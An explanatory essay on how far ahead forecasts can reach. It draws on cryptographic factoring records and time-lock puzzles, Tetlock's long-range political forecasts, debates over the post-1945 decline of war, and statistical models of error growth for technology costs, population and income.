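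Even within one method, the estimate depended on the choice of curve. In December 1993 the organisers of the RSA-129 project fitted a quadratic curve to their progress and estimated that they would need over 13 million results, far more than planned. A steeper curve fitted the newer data better and gave an estimate of 8.15 million, close to the 8.2 million they needed.

Atkins and colleagues made no firm prediction about the next target, a 512-bit number (155 digits), because the 1977 estimate had turned out so badly. They calculated that the quadratic sieve would need between half a million and a million mips years, but that a newer method, the number field sieve, would probably do better. In 1999 a team factored a 512-bit number with the number field sieve in less than 10,000 mips years, at most a fiftieth of the work calculated for the quadratic sieve.

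### A puzzle meant to last until 2034

In 1999 Rivest set another long-lasting puzzle, LCS35, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The laboratory sealed a time capsule, to be opened after 35 years or when someone solved the puzzle. The solver starts with 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large published number, and repeats this about 80 trillion times.

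Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, compares this to asking whether two women can have a baby in four and a half months. He had a shortcut because he knew the two primes that multiply to give the published number. If that number were 33, ten squarings would turn 2 into 2¹⁰²⁴, and the answer would be the remainder after dividing by 33. Someone who knows the factors 3 and 11 can divide the exponent, 1,024, by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, keep the remainder 4, and get the same answer from 2⁴ = 16.

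Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019, 15 years earlier than Rivest had expected. According to Rivest, it took him three years and three months of computing, while MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* gives three and a half years. That is about a tenth of the 35 years Rivest had expected, but the ratio overstates his error because much of the saving in computing time came from starting late.

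Rivest imagined someone who started computing in 1999 and bought the fastest new machine every year. Using the chip industry's roadmap, he expected chips to become about 13 times faster by 2012 and perhaps another five times faster by 2034. If the growth was smooth, this implies about 3,300 squarings a second in 1999 and 210,000 in 2034. On this schedule, the machines would have done only about 16% of the work in the first 17 years, so someone who started in 2016 would still have finished around 2036. Starting late would by itself cut the computing time from 35 years to about 20.

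The rest of the saving came from faster squaring. Fabrot averaged about 780,000 squarings a second, roughly 12 times what Rivest's schedule implies for those years. Processors must have been doing more work in each clock cycle and running better software for multiplying large numbers, because clock speeds had stalled at less than half of what the roadmap forecast for 2012. A second team, led by Simon Peffers, programmed special chips that ran at about 15 million squarings a second and finished in May 2019 after two months.

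Rivest's idea held up because nobody found a way to skip any of the squarings. Even the special chips finished only about 240 times faster than he had scheduled, whereas the estimate for RSA-129 was off by a factor of 240 quadrillion.

Rivest's successor puzzle, CSAIL2019, is meant to take at least 15 years, until the original date of 2034. It requires 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 72 quadrillion, or 900 times as many as the first puzzle. At the speed of Peffers's chips, that would take about 150 years. To finish by 2034, solvers would have to average ten times that speed. The new puzzle also uses a longer number, which makes each squaring slower.

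### Key lengths for each year

Lenstra and Verheul, writing in 2001, tried to build progress into their estimates. They started with DES, the American standard cipher of 1977, which has a 56-bit key. They assumed that it was safe enough for business until 1982, when breaking it took about half a million mips years. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would double every 18 months and that attackers' budgets would double every ten years. A cipher in year y should therefore withstand

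500,000 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) mips years

For 2026 this comes to about 7 × 10¹⁵. For RSA they also assumed that better methods would keep halving the attacker's work every 18 months, roughly the rate since the 1970s. This gave a minimum key length of 1,028 bits for 2002, 2,236 bits for 2026 and 4,047 bits for 2050.

They said they were not trying to predict the future, and that 1,024-bit keys would not suddenly become unsafe after 2002. Their figures mark when a key gives no more protection than DES gave in 1982. Still, events can show whether the pace they assumed was realistic.

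| RSA key | Last year it met their standard | First published factorisation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | About 1986 | 1999 | 13 years |
| 768 bits | 1994 | 2009 | 15 years |
| 829 bits | 1996 | 2020 | 24 years |
| 896 bits | 1998 | 2026 | 28 years |

If factoring had advanced at the pace they assumed, the gap would have stayed about the same. It doubled, so published factoring advanced more slowly. The team that factored the 768-bit number in 2009 made the same mistake. It thought it reasonable to expect an academic group to factor a 1,024-bit number well within ten years. Seventeen years later, the public record is 896 bits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) reports that factorization, which was done with the help of the AI model Claude. Forecasters had learned from 1977 to expect a stream of new methods, and now they expected too many. The number field sieve dates from 1988, and an engineer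 still used it, with many refinements, to factor an 862-bit number in September 2026.

The slowdown may partly reflect a lack of effort. A researcher who helped set the 2020 record told Scientific American (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*) that factoring the 862-bit number should take only about three times as much computing power as the 829-bit one. Six years is a long time to wait for a threefold increase, so people could probably have factored it sooner. A key can also be unsafe even if nobody has factored a number of its size. However, Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that 2,048-bit keys remain secure.

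Published records may also lag behind secret ones. In 1993 Michael Wiener presented a design for a million-dollar machine that would find a DES key in three and a half hours. Lenstra and Verheul recount that someone then offered him a similar, five-year-old machine for 85% of the price. That story may be a joke, but Babbage's unpublished work on the Vigenère cipher is a real example of such a lag.

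Wiener's design also shows how well people could forecast hardware. Researchers estimated in 1980 that a $50 million machine would take two days to find a DES key, which implies 100 days for a $1 million machine. If speed doubled every 18 months, the search time would fall to about six hours by 1993, close to Wiener's three and a half.

None of these calculations covers mistakes in how people use a cipher, which in Lenstra and Verheul's experience cause nearly all failures. They describe networks that accepted 14-character passwords but encrypted each half separately. A 14-character password made of letters and digits has about 10²⁵ possibilities, since each character can take 62 values. But an attacker could solve the two halves one at a time, as Kasiski did with shifts, and so had only about 7 trillion possibilities to try.

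### What has lasted

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist teaching in Paris, argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. Designers still follow this rule. It has lasted because designers who follow it assume that attackers already know the design, so they don't have to forecast what attackers will discover about it. They can also publish a cipher and invite experts to attack it before anyone depends on it. DES benefited from this. Its key was too short, but by 2001, after more than 20 years of public study, Lenstra and Verheul knew of no published attack substantially faster than trying every key.

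The one-time pad goes further, because no faster computer or new method of factoring can break it. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. The American banker Frank Miller described such a system in 1882, and engineers reinvented it around 1917. It works like the Vigenère cipher, except that the key is completely random, as long as the message, and never used again. Suppose an attacker intercepts KVG. The key ROC turns it back into THE, but HHA turns it into DOG and IVN turns it into CAT. Every three-letter message has a key that produces it from KVG, and all keys are equally likely, so the attacker learns only the message's length. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s.

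One-time pads are hard to use in practice because both sides need a secret key as long as everything they will ever send, and they must never reuse any of it. During the Second World War, Soviet code makers printed some pages of key more than once, and American codebreakers eventually read all or part of about 3,000 messages.

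## How far ahead can borders, wars and governments be forecast?

The Soviet Union, which sent those messages, broke up in 1991, and very few specialists had expected this even five years earlier. Misses like that have given political forecasters a poor reputation. In the best long-range test so far, however, specialists could tell which countries were likely to become nuclear powers within 25 years, though they were no better than other educated people at telling which borders would change. For forecasts beyond 25 years, the evidence is mostly anecdotes and statistics about past wars.

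### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997, judged in 2022

Tetlock gathered these forecasts as a sideline to a larger project on political judgment, in which experts had trouble beating simple base rates on changes of leader or policy, even only one to five years ahead. For the long-range questions, he chose things that change slowly. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. A declaration counted only if a test explosion backed it up. In 1997 he asked 34 people the same question about a slightly different list of 21. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders, such as whether part of Canada would secede or the border between Russia and Ukraine would move.

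Four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as nuclear experts, based on their own accounts of their careers and writing. Nine of the 1997 group counted as experts on borders. Over 25 years, the event asked about happened for nine of the 40 border questions and five of the 42 nuclear ones.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that always predicts no change and one that always predicts the true base rate for the given horizon. Nobody could have known that rate in advance, so beating the second rule takes skill. The table gives average Brier scores.

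| Subject | Horizon | Came true | Experts | Others | Base rate | "No change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status | 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear status | 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
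| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

Across all three horizons, the nuclear experts' average error on nuclear status was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Errors on borders also grew about 2.5 times as fast as errors on nuclear status, by roughly 0.005 a year compared with 0.002.

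The nuclear experts did well because they could distinguish the countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average chance of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters. They also raised fewer false alarms, even though people whose careers depend on a danger might be suspected of exaggerating it. When they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

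The most likely reason for the difference between the two subjects is that a bomb takes years of visible preparation. A government needs reactors or enrichment plants and a motive strong enough to outweigh sanctions. Tetlock and colleagues think the experts' forecasts might be reproduced with a few questions, such as whether a country has an active weapons programme and whether it believes its survival is at risk. Nobody has a similar list of questions for secession.

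### How much the study can bear

India, Pakistan and North Korea conducted all the nuclear tests in the study. Because there were two rounds of questions and three horizons, Pakistan's 1998 tests count five times. The statistical analysis treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as if they were separate cases, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The experts still beat the others even when only those three countries are counted.

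Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Someone who thought Brazil had a 4% chance of going nuclear gave the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. The rounding barely affects the Brier score, but it hides the differences between small probabilities, which matter for rare events. Forecasters also had only about a minute for each country.

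The researchers picked subjects where change was neither very rare nor very common, to give forecasters "a sporting chance". They think it far-fetched that anyone could name the president of the United States 25 years ahead. The results therefore show that some long-range political questions can be answered, but not what share of them can.

With so few questions, small disputes about the facts also affect the scores. The researchers decided that the border between China and India had not changed. If they had decided that it had, the average 25-year border score would have been 0.17 instead of 0.15.

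The two rates of growing error can't sensibly be extended to 150 years in a straight line. For borders, this would give a score of 0.15 + 125 × 0.005, or about 0.78, which is implausibly far above the 0.25 for constant 50–50 guessing. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves instead. On these curves, border forecasters fall to the level of 50–50 guessing just after 50 years, while nuclear experts still do much better than guessing after 100. But each curve is based on only three horizons, and its formula makes the score eventually climb towards 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong.

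These scores are also hard to extend to longer horizons because the questions ask whether something will happen by a certain date, so the base rate rises with the horizon. If disputed borders like these 40 went on changing at 23% per 25 years, the share that changed at least once in 150 years would be 1 − 0.775⁶, or about 78%. A forecaster who knew only this and answered 78% every time would score 0.17, the same as for answering 23% at 25 years. Her score would be worst at a horizon of about 70 years, when the odds were even, and would improve beyond that.

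Part of the growth in error therefore comes from the questions getting closer to even odds. Comparing the forecasters' error with that of the base-rate forecast removes most of this effect. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower at five and ten years, but only about an eighth lower at 25 years, a sixth of the way to 2176. The nuclear experts' error at 25 years was still only half that of the base-rate forecast.

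### Radical scepticism and moderate meliorism

Tetlock and colleagues present their results as evidence in a dispute between two schools. Radical sceptics think long-range political forecasting is futile. They argue that events too small for anyone to detect can change the course of history, and that nobody can tell whether other forces will then reverse the change or amplify it. If a group of forecasters does well, the sceptics attribute it to luck.

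Moderate meliorists agree that forecasters often fail and that shocks can ruin even the best forecasts. But they think societies are less sensitive to small events than sceptics suppose, because many forces resist change. They expect to find pockets of predictability, whose size depends on the subject, the period and the forecasters' skill.

Either school can explain away almost any result. Sceptics can say that the nuclear questions were easy and the years 1997 to 2022 were calm, while meliorists can say that the border study was too small or that researchers do not yet understand secession well enough. The researchers therefore want both sides to bet in advance on the size of the experts' advantage, measured as the average gap between experts' and others' scores divided by the standard deviation of those gaps. They suggest that a sceptic might bet on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1,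 and a meliorist on 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

The advantage was 0.40 on nuclear status, four of the sceptic's standard deviations from zero. On borders it was about −0.08, well within the sceptic's range and nearly two standard deviations below the meliorist's prediction. This split favours the meliorists, who expect predictability to vary by subject, whereas radical sceptics expect no advantage on any subject beyond five years. But nobody has yet shown that anything in politics stays predictable for more than 25 years, so no evidence yet contradicts the sceptics on 150-year forecasts.

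The sceptics' point about luck is hardest to answer for nuclear war. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of one within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out, they would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Because history ran only once, we can't tell whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. For the hundred years to 2097, the two groups' forecasts hardly differed, at 40% and 42%.

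### Tocqueville, Japan and the Pentagon memo

The most admired political forecast looking a century ahead is in the first volume of *Democracy in America* (1835). Alexis de Tocqueville, a French magistrate who had toured the United States, wrote that Americans and Russians each seemed destined to control the fate of half the world. He reasoned that other nations had nearly reached their natural limits, while these two were still expanding across huge territories.

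Tocqueville's 1835 forecast that America and Russia would each dominate half the world held from 1945 to 1991, about 46 of the 191 years since he made it. Because he gave no date, its accuracy depends on when someone checks it. In 1900 Britain and Germany both outranked Russia, and in 2026 China has replaced Russia as America's main rival. In a passage from the same volume that people rarely quote, Tocqueville wrongly thought the American federal government was steadily losing strength. It went on to win a civil war and become one of the most powerful governments in history.

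*The Coming War with Japan* (1991), by George Friedman and Meredith LeBard, was right about Japan's dependence on imports but wrong about how its government would respond to it. Japan still imports nearly all its oil and most of its raw materials along sea routes that the US Navy controls. Friedman and LeBard argued that the Soviet threat had held Japan and the United States together. Without it, they expected trade disputes to turn into a struggle over Asia, Japan to rearm, and a war to follow within a generation or so. But Japan's economy was already stalling when the book appeared, and the rise of China and North Korea's weapons gave the two countries new reasons to stay together. They are still allies 35 years later.

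Linton Wells, a Pentagon official, argued in a 2001 memo that planners should expect to be surprised. Donald Rumsfeld recalls in *Planning for Uncertainty* that he forwarded the memo to President Bush that April, five months before the attacks of 11 September, as the Defense Department began a strategy review. Wells went through the twentieth century decade by decade. In 1900 Britain was the strongest country, and its planners would have worried about France. By 1910 France was a friend and Germany the danger, and by 1920 Britain had beaten Germany and was competing with the American and Japanese navies. In 1930 British planners assumed there would be no major war for ten years, but one began nine years later. In 1960 few Americans had heard of Vietnam. In 1970 the Shah of Iran was a favoured American partner, but by 1980 a revolution had overthrown him. Wells concluded that he did not know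 what 2010 would look like, except that it would be very little like what people expected.

The memo is persuasive, but Wells used hindsight to choose examples of things that changed, just as admirers of Tocqueville choose theirs with hindsight. The United States had the world's largest economy in every year he covered, and a forecaster in 1900 could have predicted with some confidence that it still would in 2000. The set of rich or populous countries seldom changed within ten years, although a country's main enemy often did.

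### Is the calm since 1945 luck?

No war since 1945 has been as deadly as either world war, and historians call this period the long peace. Anyone forecasting 2176 would want to know whether it reflects a lasting change. People have been wrong about this before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, quotes a Victorian writer who concluded that wars were clearly becoming less frequent because Britain had until recently been at peace for nearly forty years.

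The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested the idea in a 2018 paper, and his *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) explains the method. He took the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 that killed at least 1,000 people in battle, and classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years on average. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

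Clauset then tested how often chance alone would produce such a calm. He simulated many histories, keeping the year in which each war began but drawing its size at random from the sizes of the 95 real wars. A simulated war in 1960 was therefore as likely to become large as one in 1860. Even so, 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so the real calm does not prove that anything has changed.

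He also worked out how long the calm would have to last to be convincing. He assumed that large wars would keep coming every 12.8 years and ran the simulations forward until 95% of them had more large wars than that rate would produce. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) gives his answer as another 100 to 140 years, which is about 2103 to 2143 counting from the end of his data in 2003. If there were no large wars at all after 2003, the date would come only a few decades sooner.

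This test can't show that the danger is unchanged. Clauset accepts that a modest fall in risk could be hidden in so few wars, though he thinks a dramatic one could not. The 62% also comes from a lenient test, which counts a calm anywhere in the 181 years. A stricter test would treat 1945 as a turning point named in advance, because of nuclear weapons or the United Nations. The same data includes 38 wars between states since 1946. If each had a 24 in 95 chance of being large, five or fewer would be large only about 6% of the time, which is close to the 5% threshold researchers usually use. Clauset's looser test guards against picking the calmest stretch after seeing the data, but there were good reasons to pick 1945 anyway.

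Two groups of critics found more evidence of change. In *On the Decline of War*, Spagat and van Weezel (2018) included civil wars and divided deaths by the world's population. By that measure, the three deadliest of the 574 wars in their main dataset, the two world wars and the American Civil War, began before 1946. If later wars had been as likely as earlier ones to reach that size, there would still have been a 17% chance that none of the 212 later wars did. When they moved the dividing line to 1950, the eight deadliest wars had all begun before it, and for many size thresholds the corresponding probability dropped below 5%.

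Spagat and van Weezel's result depends heavily on dividing by population, and they found nothing similar without that step. Clauset objects that population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always makes violence seem to decline. Deaths per head measure how likely an average person is to die in a war, while total deaths measure how destructive wars are. Spagat and van Weezel say that their finding doesn't refute Clauset's. They also point out that the 5% threshold is arbitrary. If a hundred more peaceful years would discredit the idea that nothing has changed, fifty would already make it doubtful.

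*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) provides a stronger challenge, because it uses battle deaths from the same 95 wars and estimates from the data when the pattern of war sizes changed, rather than choosing a date. The most likely date was 1950. Hjort told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) lists the 1830s, 1910 and 1994 as further candidates from another study. With so many possible dates, the case for a change around 1950 is reasonable but far from settled.

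The dispute matters less for a 150-year forecast than it might seem. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which compounds to about 57% over 150 years. If the rate has halved since 1950, the chance is still about 34%. Both figures assume that nuclear weapons won't make such a war much rarer or much deadlier than the past suggests, and nobody knows whether that is true.

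Recent years have not been peaceful by other measures. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts 65 active conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since 1946, and more than 255,000 deaths from organised violence. Conflicts between states rose from four to eight in a year, a record according to *UCDP* (Gunnarsson, 2026). That year's death toll was about 3 per 100,000 people, compared with 781 battle deaths per 100,000 over the whole of the Second World War, by Spagat and van Weezel's count.

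### Decisions, rivals and runaway wars

Political forecasters mostly extend trends. Kaplan (2020) writes in *The Perils of Forecasting* that trends are often all they have to go on, even 5 to 15 years ahead. But a few people can break a political trend, unlike a trend in population. Soviet leaders sent tanks to keep communist governments in power in Hungary in 1956 and in Czechoslovakia in 1968. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev chose not to intervene, and within about two years East Germany and the Soviet Union had disappeared. Tetlock's 1988 questionnaire did not ask about Ukraine or Kazakhstan, because neither was yet an independent country. By the 1997 round, both had inherited Soviet nuclear warheads and given them up.

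Votes can be just as close. In 2014 Scotland rejected independence by 55% to 45%, so about one voter in twenty could have reversed the result by switching sides. A forecaster in 1997 might have judged the strength of Scottish nationalism perfectly and still been unable to tell which side would win.

Rivals also react to one another. Libya was trying to build a nuclear bomb in 1997, but American and British officials were watching, and in 2003 they intercepted a shipment of parts for enriching uranium. Libya gave up the programme that year. A forecaster who assumed in 1997 that the effort would continue would have expected it to succeed eventually. Forecasting whether a government will succeed requires predicting what its opponents will notice, what they will do about it and how the government will respond.

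The size of wars is even harder to forecast than their outbreak. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) tracks yearly battle deaths in conflicts from 1946 to 2008. Deaths were about as likely to rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next as to fall by the same factor. The civil war in Guatemala killed around 2,000 people a year for most of three decades, but briefly killed 10,000 a year in the early 1980s. Very large civil wars tended to calm down, but the researchers found no such tendency in wars between states, which can keep growing.

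A few wars account for most battle deaths. The median war between states since 1823 killed about 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million, about 2,100 times as many. Someone could correctly forecast the number of wars between 2026 and 2176 and still have almost no idea how many people they would kill.

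## How fast does uncertainty grow as the horizon lengthens?

Prices, populations and incomes change much more steadily than the death tolls of wars. For these quantities, statisticians can estimate the likely size of a forecast's error at each horizon and partly check those estimates against past data. A typical 150-year forecast might be wrong by a factor of 1.6 for the population of a rich country, but by a factor of 12 or more for the cost of a technology.

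### A trend with yearly shocks

A product's price might fall by about 5% a year on average, faster in some years and slower in others. Using the natural logarithm of the price simplifies the arithmetic, because equal percentage changes become equal steps. In a random walk with drift, the logarithm moves each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of σ. If σ is 0.1, the price typically ends the year about 10% above or below where the drift alone would have taken it. The shocks are permanent, so after a 10% jump the price continues from its new level instead of returning to its old path.

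A forecaster predicting the price τ years ahead doesn't know the true drift, so she takes the average yearly change over the past m years and multiplies it by τ.

Future shocks are one source of error. Each year's shock has a variance (the square of its typical size) of σ², and the variances of independent shocks add, so τ years of shocks have a variance of τσ². The typical error is the square root of that, σ√τ. A horizon four times as long therefore only doubles this error, because shocks in opposite directions partly cancel.

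The other source of uncertainty is error in the estimated drift. The forecaster estimates the drift as the average of m yearly changes, which has a variance of σ²/m. The forecast repeats the same error every year, so after τ years the total error is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large, or σ²τ²/m.

The past shocks that misled her about the drift are independent of the future ones, so the two variances add:

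variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

The table works this out for σ = 0.1 and 50 years of past data.

| Horizon | τ + τ²/m | Typical error in the logarithm | Typical error factor | Share of variance due to misjudged drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 12 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 17% |
| 50 years | 100 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 50% |
| 100 years | 300 | 1.73 | 5.7 | 67% |
| 150 years | 600 | 2.45 | 12 | 75% |

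An error factor of 12 means that the true price has about a two-in-three chance of lying between a twelfth of the forecast and twelve times the forecast. To be 95% sure, the forecaster would have to allow a factor of about 130 each way. With 150 years of past data, the error factor would fall to 5.7, and even if she knew the drift exactly, it would still be 3.4.

### Tests on past technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws of progress on the yearly costs and production of 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. The researchers fitted each law to the data up to a past date and checked its forecasts against the later data. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, did best. Moore's law, in the general form that cost falls by a fixed percentage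 each year, came close behind. The two laws give the same forecast when production grows at a steady rate, as it roughly had for nearly all the technologies. A formula that combined them fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

They also forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels, using data up to 2009. The expected error was a factor of about two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

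Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, replaced this fitted error curve with the formula above and tested the formula on 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They estimated the drift for each forecast from only the five latest yearly changes, which let them make 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, even after a correction for estimating σ from so few years.

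The likely reason is that shocks come in runs, so an unusually good year tends to follow another good year and fewer shocks cancel. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this tendency and found that a value of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every horizon. But they chose that value to fit the errors, and the value estimated from the individual records was only about 0.25. The correction therefore describes past errors well, but the explanation for it is less certain. In the table's example, the correction raises the typical error factor at 150 years from 12 to 29.

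The test was also somewhat easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. They judged this from the complete records, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. They report similar results for horizons of up to 73 years, but every forecast beyond 34 years is for one product, American milk.

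Their forecast for solar panels shows how to use the method. In 2013 panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity, and the price had been falling by about 10% a year. Continuing that trend gave a central forecast of 15 cents in 2030, with a 5% chance that panels would cost more than in 2013. By 2024 the wholesale price of Chinese panels was around 10 cents, well below the central forecast of 27 cents for that year but inside the 95% range.

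Technologies that improve quickly are also harder to forecast. The price of American milk fell by about 2% a year with a σ of 0.02, while the cost of a transistor fell by about 40% a year with a σ of 0.24. Applied to each product's own record, the uncorrected formula gives a typical error factor at 150 years of 1.5 for milk and about 740 for transistors.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) extends the method to Wright's law. In most of its tests, forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between the two is only weak evidence that either is right.

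### Population and Keyfitz's rule

In 1981 the demographer Nathan Keyfitz scored about 1,100 population forecasts that the United Nations had made between 1958 and 1968, covering every country with more than a million people. For each one, he calculated the error in the average yearly growth rate. According to Pflaumer, the typical error was 0.3 percentage points for developed countries and 0.6 for developing ones, and it hardly depended on the horizon.

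If the error in the annual growth rate stays constant, the error in the projected population compounds. Over 150 years, an error of 0.3 percentage points makes the projection wrong by a factor of about 1.6, and an error of 0.6 points makes it wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

A misjudged drift produces a constant error in the growth rate. If new shocks had caused most of the error, they would have partly cancelled out, and the error in the average growth rate would have shrunk at longer horizons. *The Accuracy of Population Projections* (Stoto, 1983) found the same constant error in American projections. Those starting from 1945 put growth about one percentage point a year too low, whether measured over 5 years or 30. Those starting from 1950 were too low by only about 0.1 points, and later ones were too high because demographers, having missed the baby boom, expected it to continue. The starting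 year explained more than 95% of the variation in these errors, and the horizon explained almost none.

Stoto used such errors to put a range around the Census Bureau's projection for 2000. Starting from 1975, he gave a two-in-three chance that the population would be between 241 and 280 million, and a 95% chance that it would be between 224 and 302 million. The census counted 281 million, just outside the narrower range.

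Keyfitz could check horizons of little more than 20 years, so applying his rule to 150 years goes far beyond his evidence. Some older forecasts support the rule. Pritchett's forecast for 2000 had a growth-rate error of 0.3 percentage points over a century, and Wigglesworth's was about 0.5 points too high over the 200 years to 1975. But Wigglesworth's error had been only 0.04 points after 125 years, and Notestein's 1945 forecast for North America was wrong by 1 point over 55 years. Whether the rule holds also depends on the forecasting method. When Pflaumer assumed that the last decade's growth rate would continue, the typical error rose from 0.41 points at 10 years to 0.74 at 100.

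More research on why people have children has not solved the problem. *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (Keyfitz, 1982) cites studies showing that birth rates fall as literacy rises and fewer infants die. To use that finding, a demographer has to forecast literacy and infant deaths, which is no easier than forecasting birth rates. Demographers also knew that birth rates usually fall some time after death rates do, but not how long the delay would be.

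The world total should be easier to forecast than one country's population, because migration between countries doesn't affect it and some national errors cancel. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) uses projections in which the world's population peaks at about 11 billion around 2130 and falls to 7.3 billion in 2300, with a 90% range of 2.8 to 21 billion for 2300. That range implies a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points in the annual growth rate, smaller than Keyfitz found for developed countries over a much shorter time. The range may therefore be too narrow, unless national errors largely cancel.

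### Income over a century

Economists who forecast growth have to allow for the possibility that the average growth rate itself will change. Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) combined a survey of experts with a statistical model. Their central estimate was that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year between 2010 and 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Over 90 years, an error of one standard deviation in the growth rate changes the final level of output per person by a factor of about 2.7.

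Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, reached a similar result from the records of 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. Their model has one slowly changing growth trend for the whole world and places each country above or below it. Countries move back towards the trend very slowly. Most estimates of the time a country needs to close half of its gap fall between 78 and 502 years, so many countries that are poor in 2026 would still be relatively poor in 2176.

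For the world as a whole, the model predicts growth of 2.0% a year over the next century, with a two-in-three chance that the rate falls between 1.1% and 3.0%. After 100 years, people would be three times as rich at the low end and about twenty times as rich at the high end. If the same range of growth rates held for 150 years, the typical error would be a factor of about four.

Uncertainty about future income grows with the horizon, even though the range for average growth rates narrows. For the United States, average growth has a two-in-three chance of falling between 0.6% and 2.7% a year over 50 years, and between 0.7% and 2.6% over 100. The range narrows because good and bad decades partly cancel out, but small differences in growth compound into large differences in income. Americans would be nearly three times as rich at the top of the 50-year range as at the bottom, and nearly seven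 times as rich at the top of the 100-year range as at the bottom.

These ranges rest partly on judgement. Their width depends on how much the world's growth trend can change over time, and Müller and his co-authors found that 118 years of data provided very little information about that. When they assumed larger changes, the range widened and the central forecast fell. Rennert and colleagues combined this kind of model with expert opinion to forecast growth to 2300. Their 90% range for average growth, 0.17% to 2.7% a year, would make people in 2300 between 1.6 and about 1,700 times as rich as in 2020.

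### Why averages can outlast details

A process can be unpredictable even without random shocks. One example starts with a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by one minus itself and then by four, and repeats the calculation on the result. Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 give 0.994 and 0.996 at the third step, but 0.04 and 0.62 at the tenth. Small differences roughly double at each step, so measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to the starting point chaos.

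In 1961, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that had rounded one number from 0.506127 to 0.506. After about two simulated months, the weather in the new run no longer resembled the weather in the original. Forecasts of actual weather on a particular day stop being useful after about two weeks. Better measurements extend that limit only slightly, because the smallest disturbances in the air grow fastest.

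But the average of the numbers in the simple example is easy to predict. From almost any starting point, a long run averages 0.5, because the rule keeps the numbers between 0 and 1 and the sequence soon loses all trace of where it began. Climate, the average of weather over many years, behaves similarly. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Chicago on 10 July 2176, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January, because the Earth's tilt gives the city more sunlight in summer.

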